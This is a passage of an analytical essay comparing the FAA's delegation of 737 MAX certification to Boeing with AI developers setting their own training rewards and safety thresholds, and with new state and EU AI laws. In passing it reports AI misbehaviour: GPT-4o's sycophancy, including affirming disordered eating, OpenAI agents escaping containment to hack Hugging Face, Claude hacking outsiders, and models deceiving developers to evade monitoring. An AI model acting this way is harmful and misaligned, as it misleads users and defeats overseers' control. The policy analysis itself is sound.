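The representatives were supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### The software that pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. As a result, the control column's resistance slackened in some steep manoeuvres, which the certification rules did not allow. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

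In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Even so, in a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four of Boeing's representatives knew about the test. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that anyone did.

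In June 2013, Boeing employees recorded a worry that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and a representative agreed. More training would have been expensive because Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots, and by 2017 Southwest had 200 on firm order.

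Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and had described it as new. The committee accepts that the FAA knew MCAS existed, so the dispute is over how much Boeing explained and to whom.

Test pilots had found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, so on 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved the most important change to MCAS. The new version also worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly, and the remaining safeguard was the crew's reaction. A safer version that Boeing had already built for a military tanker used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

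Boeing did not re-evaluate the system for single or multiple failures after the redesign. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover the change. Some FAA offices knew more about the change than others.

| FAA office | Its task | When it learned of the redesign |
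|---|---|---|
| Test pilots in the Seattle certification office | Check how the aircraft handled | During flight tests in 2016 |
| Boeing oversight office | Supervise Boeing's representatives | After the first crash |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Decide what training pilots needed | After the first crash |

Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the Aircraft Evaluation Group for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. An FAA official agreed, unaware that the system had just become more powerful. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

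That June, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down if the readings were faulty. Nobody passed the concerns to the FAA.

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. At first it kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the second because of errors and, at the same time, delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March.

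Faulty sensor data made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in 2019.

### Delegation, concealment or engineering error

The House committee blames faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and weak oversight, and attributes the weak oversight to regulatory capture. The Transportation Department's inspector general was less critical, finding in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The report also found that inadequate FAA guidance on new technology in existing models, together with gaps in communication, led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

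Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash criticised Boeing's reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manuals. It also described failures by people outside Boeing. A mechanic had fitted a badly repaired sensor the day before the crash, and the previous crew had switched off the stabiliser's motor to regain control but had not recorded this in the log. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, attributed the crash there to repeated MCAS commands. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance.

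There is good evidence of concealment in one part of the process. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud. But concealment can't explain why the FAA's test pilots, who knew about the redesign, did not tell their colleagues.

Delegation, too, is only a partial explanation. The FAA never delegated the decision about the flight manual, and it still got that decision wrong because its information was out of date. Keeping the safety analyses as well might not have helped, because the FAA's own review after the first crash concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from Boeing's safety assessment.

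The hazard came from engineering choices, especially the reliance on one sensor. Delegation mattered because the people best placed to notice the hazard worked for Boeing, and those who did notice it had no duty to tell the regulator. The FAA's draft review of the case found no breach of its rules, which suggests that enforcing the same rules more strictly would not have been enough.

### Was the FAA captured?

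The economist George Stigler gave capture theory its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A few firms each have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, so they organise and offer politicians votes and money. The cost is spread over millions of people, so each has little reason to study the issue.

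The growth of delegation partly fits this account. In 2012, Congress told the FAA to work with industry on its certification process. An FAA manager and a Boeing employee jointly chaired the resulting committee, and the FAA followed its advice to expand delegation. However, Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that protect firms from competition, whereas Boeing was under heavy competitive pressure from Airbus, which gave it a reason to want quick certification and cheap pilot training.

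Later writers have described how an industry can capture its regulator without a political bargain. A regulator that depends on the industry for facts and experts may come to see problems as the industry does. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's representatives made this a real danger. In an FAA survey from 2019–2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service said outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of staff invited to take the wider survey replied, so unhappy employees may be overrepresented.

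Dependence of this kind doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard unless the industry also acted deliberately to turn policy away from the public interest. MCAS fits that standard poorly because, although Boeing deliberately limited scrutiny, the FAA offices that approved the aircraft didn't know what they were approving. A regulator that makes a bad decision because a company misled it may still be trying to serve the public.

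FAA specialists and senior managers disagreed over the safety of the MAX's rudder cable. Fragments from an exploding engine could cut the cable, and FAA rules require designers to minimise that kind of danger. In January 2017, a panel of FAA experts found that the proposed way of meeting the rule was not safe enough, and a review board agreed. At least 18 FAA officials opposed the design. Senior managers approved it anyway, replying that the agency had followed its rules and procedures. The FAA had the information and, in the judgement of its own specialists, chose the less safe option. The House committee sees this as bias towards Boeing, but the approval alone doesn't show what Boeing did to obtain it or whether the managers would have decided differently without pressure.

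The Senate Commerce Committee found more direct evidence of influence. It concluded that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator trials of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure, during tests to return the MAX to service. It also reported that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

The evidence better supports the claim that some FAA decisions were captured than the claim that the whole agency was. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm. Given the safety record of American airlines, any capture of the FAA could only be weak.

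### Reform and the return of Boeing's authority

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses several of these failures. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA may not delegate decisions on critical systems until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The FAA must also approve each of the manufacturer's representatives. These representatives may contact FAA staff directly, and managers who interfere with their work face fines.

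Two months later, the inspector general was still unsure that the FAA could detect serious new risks at Boeing, and made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the inspector general's view that "much work remains". In 2024, an expert panel set up under the new law found that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

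The FAA had also taken back the final check on individual aircraft. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in 2022. These checks did not prevent the next serious accident, in January 2024, when a panel called a door plug blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing workers had removed the plug during a repair and had not put back the bolts that held it. By the time the aircraft was ready for delivery, interior fittings covered the place where the bolts were missing, so an inspector from either Boeing or the FAA would probably not have noticed. Nobody died. The FAA afterwards limited production to 38 of the jets a month.

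From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that their findings were similar and that in July 2026 the FAA decided to return the task to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The decision followed an eight-month safety review, according to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026). By that summer, the production limit had risen to 47 a month.

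Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test delegation because both sets of inspectors checked the same kinds of aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing knew about the comparison and wanted its authority back, which gave it a reason to be strict during the trial. The incentive was the opposite in the German bank data, where the low estimates appeared where they saved the bank capital. Occasional unannounced checks by the FAA would show whether the two sets of inspectors continue to agree.

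The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production, where they might have caught the missing bolts. The July decision applies only to the final check on finished aircraft. For new designs, where the MCAS failure began, safety still depends on the protections in the 2020 law and on whether Boeing's representatives use them.

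## AI developers that set their own reward weights and safety thresholds

The companies that build the most capable AI models have mostly needed nobody's approval to sell them, whereas Boeing could not sell the 737 MAX without a certificate from the FAA. New laws are starting to change this for AI companies. The companies choose the rewards used to train a model, the tests it must pass and the level of danger at which they would hold it back. OpenAI has described in detail how a change to its rewards went wrong in 2025. Changes to safety thresholds are harder to judge, because a company can have both good and self-serving reasons for them.

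### The flattering chatbot

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, a tendency known as sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations, and it answered, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

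OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that training combines several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

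Two changes to reward weights can each be harmless alone but together make training favour flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change gives user ratings a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.75 overall and the flattering one 0.675, so training favours honesty. If a second change adds another quarter, the scores become 0.70 and 0.75, and training favours flattery. OpenAI likewise reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

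OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. Results on its standard tests of ability and behaviour were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests focused mostly on harm caused by malicious users and on answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

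The user trial was a particularly weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A model that had learned to please users would score well on both the reward and those ratings.

The only warning came from some of the expert human testers who talked with the model before release. They said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the good test results over these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

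OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measurements look good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

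OpenAI's model drifted into being more sycophantic. Nobody intended this, and no single change revealed the danger. OpenAI could correct it within days because millions of people could see the flattery and complain. If a model became more willing to help with a dangerous experiment, there might be no complaints, because the people who noticed would be those who wanted the help.

### How a safety framework works

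AI companies have written safety frameworks for these less visible dangers. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) describes the structure they share. A company names a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice build a biological weapon, and tests how close new models are to it. A model that reaches the threshold needs specified safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft or filters that block dangerous requests. The company then decides whether the safeguards are good enough and is supposed to hold the model back if they are not.

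| Company | Framework | First published | Name for its thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | AI Safety Levels |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | High and Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Critical Capability Levels |

Each company writes its own safety thresholds, designs the tests, judges the results and can revise the whole policy. In safety training terms, it controls the limit, the measurement and the update rule. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, gave firms similar freedom, but outsiders could at least compare the firms' public emissions data.

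The frameworks have still affected what companies do. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after tests showed significant progress in cybersecurity. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #181* that OpenAI put the model in its Critical category but continued to plan a wide release.

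### Commitments that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

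The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's unprotected model already gives instructions for a cyberattack, strict filters on ChatGPT may inconvenience legitimate users while barely slowing an attacker. But a second unprotected source can still add to the danger, for example by being cheaper or easier to use. The clause also lets the least careful developer influence other developers' limits. If that developer's safeguards rate 4 on some scale and OpenAI's rate 10, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective, as long as it judged the added risk to be small. A third company with a similar clause could then cite both to justify weakening its own safeguards.

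In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, and warned that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The company has since strengthened the framework, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its original policy committed it to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. The third version, published in February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed this change among its retreats and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility.

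### The case for loosening

The companies have serious arguments against strict rules, the first being that dangerous abilities are hard to define and test. A threshold written in 2023 had to describe abilities that no model had yet shown, and later tests often gave unclear results. A model can answer every exam question about dangerous biology correctly and still be little help in a laboratory. Strict rules tied to such a test could stop a safe model or let a dangerous one through.

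Some commitments may also be impossible for one company to meet. For example, protecting a model from the most capable state hackers probably requires government help. Calian and colleagues studied a similar problem in agents given impossible cost limits, where a strict penalty ruined an agent's performance and the agent still exceeded the limit.

The third argument is that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the careless ones will lead the field. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible development is possible and so raises standards elsewhere. He argues that this works far better when the company is at the frontier. He also lists decisions that cost Anthropic money, including strict filters on biology, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

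The competitive argument against pausing depends on how likely a rival is to pause too. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful company brings a 2% risk of catastrophe if it leads and a careless rival brings 5%, and that each is equally likely to lead. The overall risk is then 3.5%. If the careful company pauses and its rival continues, the risk rises to 5%. But if there is a probability p that the rival would pause too, and a joint pause removes the risk, the risk after pausing is 5% × (1 − p), which is lower than 3.5% whenever p is above 30%. The calculation also assumes that the careful company really is safer, which the company has an interest in believing.

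The arguments about science and feasibility are weaker reasons for dropping the pause than the competitive argument. An unclear test is a good reason to write a better test or leave a wider margin. Anthropic wrote its commitment to pause for exactly the situation in which a company cannot build the required safeguards. On their own, these difficulties would justify revising the thresholds but not continuing past them.

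### What outside reviewers found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In earlier editions, it collected public documents and survey answers from the companies, and a panel of independent experts graded them on more than 30 indicators, including the quality of their frameworks. In December 2025, the panel found that the companies' safety practices fell "far short of emerging global standards", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). Of the five American companies, only Meta did not answer the survey for that edition, Fortune (2025) reports.

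The July 2026 edition of a study that grades AI companies found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had been "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

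Four competitors weakened their commitments, which counts against the idea of a race to the top, though standards might have fallen further without Anthropic. The list of changes is more informative than the grades. No company scored above a C+ in the 2025 index either, so the top grade did not reflect the weaker commitments. Expert panels also grade mostly what companies disclose, so a company with good practices and poor documentation will score badly.

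METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, has looked more closely at Anthropic, which now publishes Risk Reports estimating the danger from its own models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page August report raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse that it did not notice for eleven months.

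The METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

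The reason for the low rating matters more than the rating. So and colleagues found that one working safeguard can hide the loss of another. Limited capability can hide weak monitoring in the same way, because a model that can't do much damage will leave a good safety record whether or not the monitoring works. As models become more capable, that protection disappears, and the record so far gives little indication of whether the other safeguards will hold.

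METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

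*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, an important threshold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

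Outside review has also changed what Anthropic publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. According to Akinai (2026), in the Japanese newspaper *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team since October, and Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis. The nuclear industry's inspectors had comparable access but kept their evaluations private. METR can publish its conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the evidence.

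### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way competent, well-meaning people come to accept rising danger. They break a safety norm repeatedly without disaster until the breach becomes the new norm. Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had shown damage on earlier flights, and each time the shuttle returned safely, NASA became more willing to treat the damage as acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers from the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but were overruled.

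A run of successes can make a system seem safer than it is. The Challenger disaster happened on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38%.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the theory to AI companies. They identify four mechanisms:

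- **Production pressure** shifts the burden of proof, so that people who urge caution have to show that a release is dangerous.
- **False assurance** comes from earlier releases that caused no disaster and from good benchmark scores.
- **Structural secrecy** keeps warnings from reaching the people who decide, simply because large organisations divide up their work.
- **Weak independent oversight** follows when companies define, run and enforce their own tests.

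The flattery incident fits parts of this description. OpenAI had test results in favour of launching and only vague impressions against it, so it launched. It later promised to let such impressions block a release, which would shift some of the burden of proof back to those who want to launch.

The paper is much weaker as evidence that AI companies are drifting towards disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous failures, Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that these cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. Many organisations under the same pressure never have a disaster, and a study of failures alone can't show what those organisations did differently. The Boeing case is also an imperfect match, because NASA engineers had seen damaged seals on many flights, whereas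 Boeing had no long record of harmless MCAS failures to get used to.

The paper's evidence on AI is largely resignations by safety researchers, revisions to company policies and the gap between benchmark scores and real behaviour. Barkett and colleagues concede that all of this evidence is also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They add that AI developers know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, although awareness alone may not prevent the process.

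Calvin's list contains an example closer to Vaughan's theory. After incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, Anthropic told Congress that the cause was best understood as a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. NASA similarly treated the worrying damage to its seals as a familiar, less serious problem. Unlike NASA, which did not correct its position before the launch, Anthropic later withdrew from its own, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

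### Telling recalibration from drift

A company should change its thresholds as it learns, so a revision alone does not show that it is normalising danger. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether revisions tend to follow new safety findings, which would point to learning, or competitive events such as a rival's release, which would point to normalising danger. They propose coding every published version of the frameworks to test this, but have not yet done so.

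Timing alone can mislead, because a rival's release can change the real risk as well as the commercial pressure. Other evidence would help.

| Evidence | Recalibration | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| What came before the change | New findings about danger or about the tests | A rival's release, or a model close to the threshold |
| Direction over many revisions | Some requirements tighten | Nearly all loosen |
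| Result under the old rule | Published beside the new result | Missing |
| Safeguards after the change | Replaced by others of similar strength | Removed without replacement |

The third row is the easiest to act on. A raised limit can hide a breach, as it did for the speed robot, so a company could test each new model against both the old and new thresholds for a year after any revision. Readers can then ask why a model passed only the new threshold.

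Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a plausible example of a developer changing a safety threshold to suit itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to this threshold and to the one for novel biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. The company had a sound reason to revise the research threshold, since its best tests had become too easy to distinguish between models. But it made the revision when its models were close to the threshold, which is when a company gains most from moving it. The unfavourable disclosures in the same report, including the eleven-month gap, are some evidence against a purely self-serving explanation.

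Anthropic openly announced and defended the removal of its pause commitment, so this was a deliberate decision rather than drift. The company accepted more risk from its own models in the hope of reducing the total risk. Whether that was right depends mainly on how rivals would have responded to a pause, which can't be determined from a history of policy revisions.

OpenAI's clause should be easier to judge if the company ever uses it, because OpenAI has promised to announce the adjustment. The most useful further evidence would be the assessment behind the adjustment, with the date staff first proposed it and the test results they had by then. Evaluators with METR's level of access could check those records, provided OpenAI let them publish their findings.

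## Laws that tell AI developers to write their own safety rules

California, New York and the European Union have begun to give AI developers' safety frameworks legal force. Developers still decide most of what goes into these frameworks, while public authorities supervise how developers write, follow and change them. Regulators also use this approach, called meta-regulation, for banks' risk models, but they check those more closely. Under all three regimes, a developer can legally lower its own standard if it discloses the change.

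### California's SB 53

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summed up the approach as "trust but verify". Senate Bill 53, which became law that September, puts it into practice. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ calculations. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. Developers decide how capable a model must be to count as dangerous, and they choose the tests and safeguards.

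Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model that scores above 50 on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons, and its new model scores 60. If it releases the model anyway, it breaks its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. It can instead raise the threshold to 70 and release the model. It has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, which no official has to accept. It must also summarise its risk assessment by the day of release and may not make materially misleading statements, so it would struggle to hide the change.

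Developers must justify only "material" changes, and the law does not define "material". Under this rule, the committee that raised the speed robot's limit by a tenth at each meeting might never have had to explain the increases. The law also makes vague promises safer for developers than precise ones, since a promise of 200 hours of outside testing is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate" testing. However, the framework must cover how the developer updates it, so a developer that wanted to bind itself could promise 90 days' notice before loosening a threshold. Skipping the notice would then be a violation.

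The public sees the framework and summaries of the tests, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Those summaries are exempt from public records law. The $1 million penalty is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and bad publicity might cost the company more.

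### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, says it harmonises directly with SB 53. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and have 30 days to publish and justify any material change to it. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes a prediction that companies will redact these frameworks more heavily than their public reports on each model.

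New York's supervision may turn out stronger than California's. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules to implement the law. To operate a frontier model in New York, large developers must file a disclosure and pay a share of the office's costs, according to PolicyRisk. The office could probably demand more detailed frameworks, but it is less clear that it could set the thresholds itself.

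According to *Beyond Training*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers of such models must assess and reduce those risks, and they can show that they have done so by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Every signatory must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but it sets its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable. *Beyond Training* cites a critique that the Act leaves too much of the definition of risk to private companies.

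The EU's AI Office receives more information than the American states do. Signatories of the code must give it their unredacted frameworks and a report on each model, and must normally use independent evaluators as well as their own staff. When they change a framework, they must record what changed and why, and send the AI Office the new version within five business days. The public may get only a summary. Breaking one's own framework may be evidence of a breach of the Act, though it isn't an offence in itself. The European Commission can impose fines for breaches of the Act, a power that began in August 2026 under the Act's timetable. Meta declined to sign the code, so it has to show compliance another way.

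| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the danger threshold | Developer | Developer | Developer, for dangers named in the code |
| Who measures | Developer, with outside testers optional | Developer | Developer, normally with outside evaluators |
| Who sees the evidence | Public sees summaries; state also gets confidential reports | Public sees redacted documents; state gets incident reports | AI Office sees full documents; public may see summaries |
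| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| Lowering one's own standard | Allowed, with published reasons within 30 days | Allowed, with published reasons within 30 days | Allowed if the Act's duties are still met, with notice to the AI Office |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind, and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This pace of change is a good argument against writing today's tests into a statute, but a weaker one against having a regulator approve changes to the thresholds, since the regulator could update its view as often as the developer does.

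### SB 53 in its first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, November 2026) is the fullest guide to applying California's SB 53. It presents the law as a way to collect evidence while nobody yet knows which stricter rules would work. Officials still have to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports. The report also finds that California needs better evaluators, more information about serious incidents and a plan for AI that automates its own development.

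The gap in incident reporting became obvious in 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold is high. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and other harm that results from one of the law's catastrophic risks. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 does not require them to report many problems that have not yet hurt anyone, the kind of problem the nuclear industry's inspectors looked for.

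Verification is also weak. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Under the statute, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no right to inspect a model or repeat a test.

That makes whistleblowers important. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed their protection. The new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. At Boeing, the representatives who knew about the dangerous simulator test had no duty to tell the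 regulator. SB 53 gives safety staff a protected way to tell regulators about dangers, but doesn't require them to do so.

California has started to add checks. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws. SB 813 creates state-approved auditors whom developers may choose to hire, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. On 18 November, the state published recommendations under which it, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards. The state would also require independent testing throughout development and be able to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

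Legislators introduced bills along these lines on 7 December. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the Assure Act, or AB 1, would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. SB 27 goes further. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports both bills, explains in *RTFB* that it would limit the computing power companies can devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and let the government adjust the limits over time. Neither bill is law, and Moses notes that California bills usually don't take effect until the January after they pass.

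### The Joint Commitment and a private standards body

Federal policy relies on the companies' consent. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe it as a set of voluntary commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, summarises it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The agreement also calls for board oversight and leaves room for federal legislation, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

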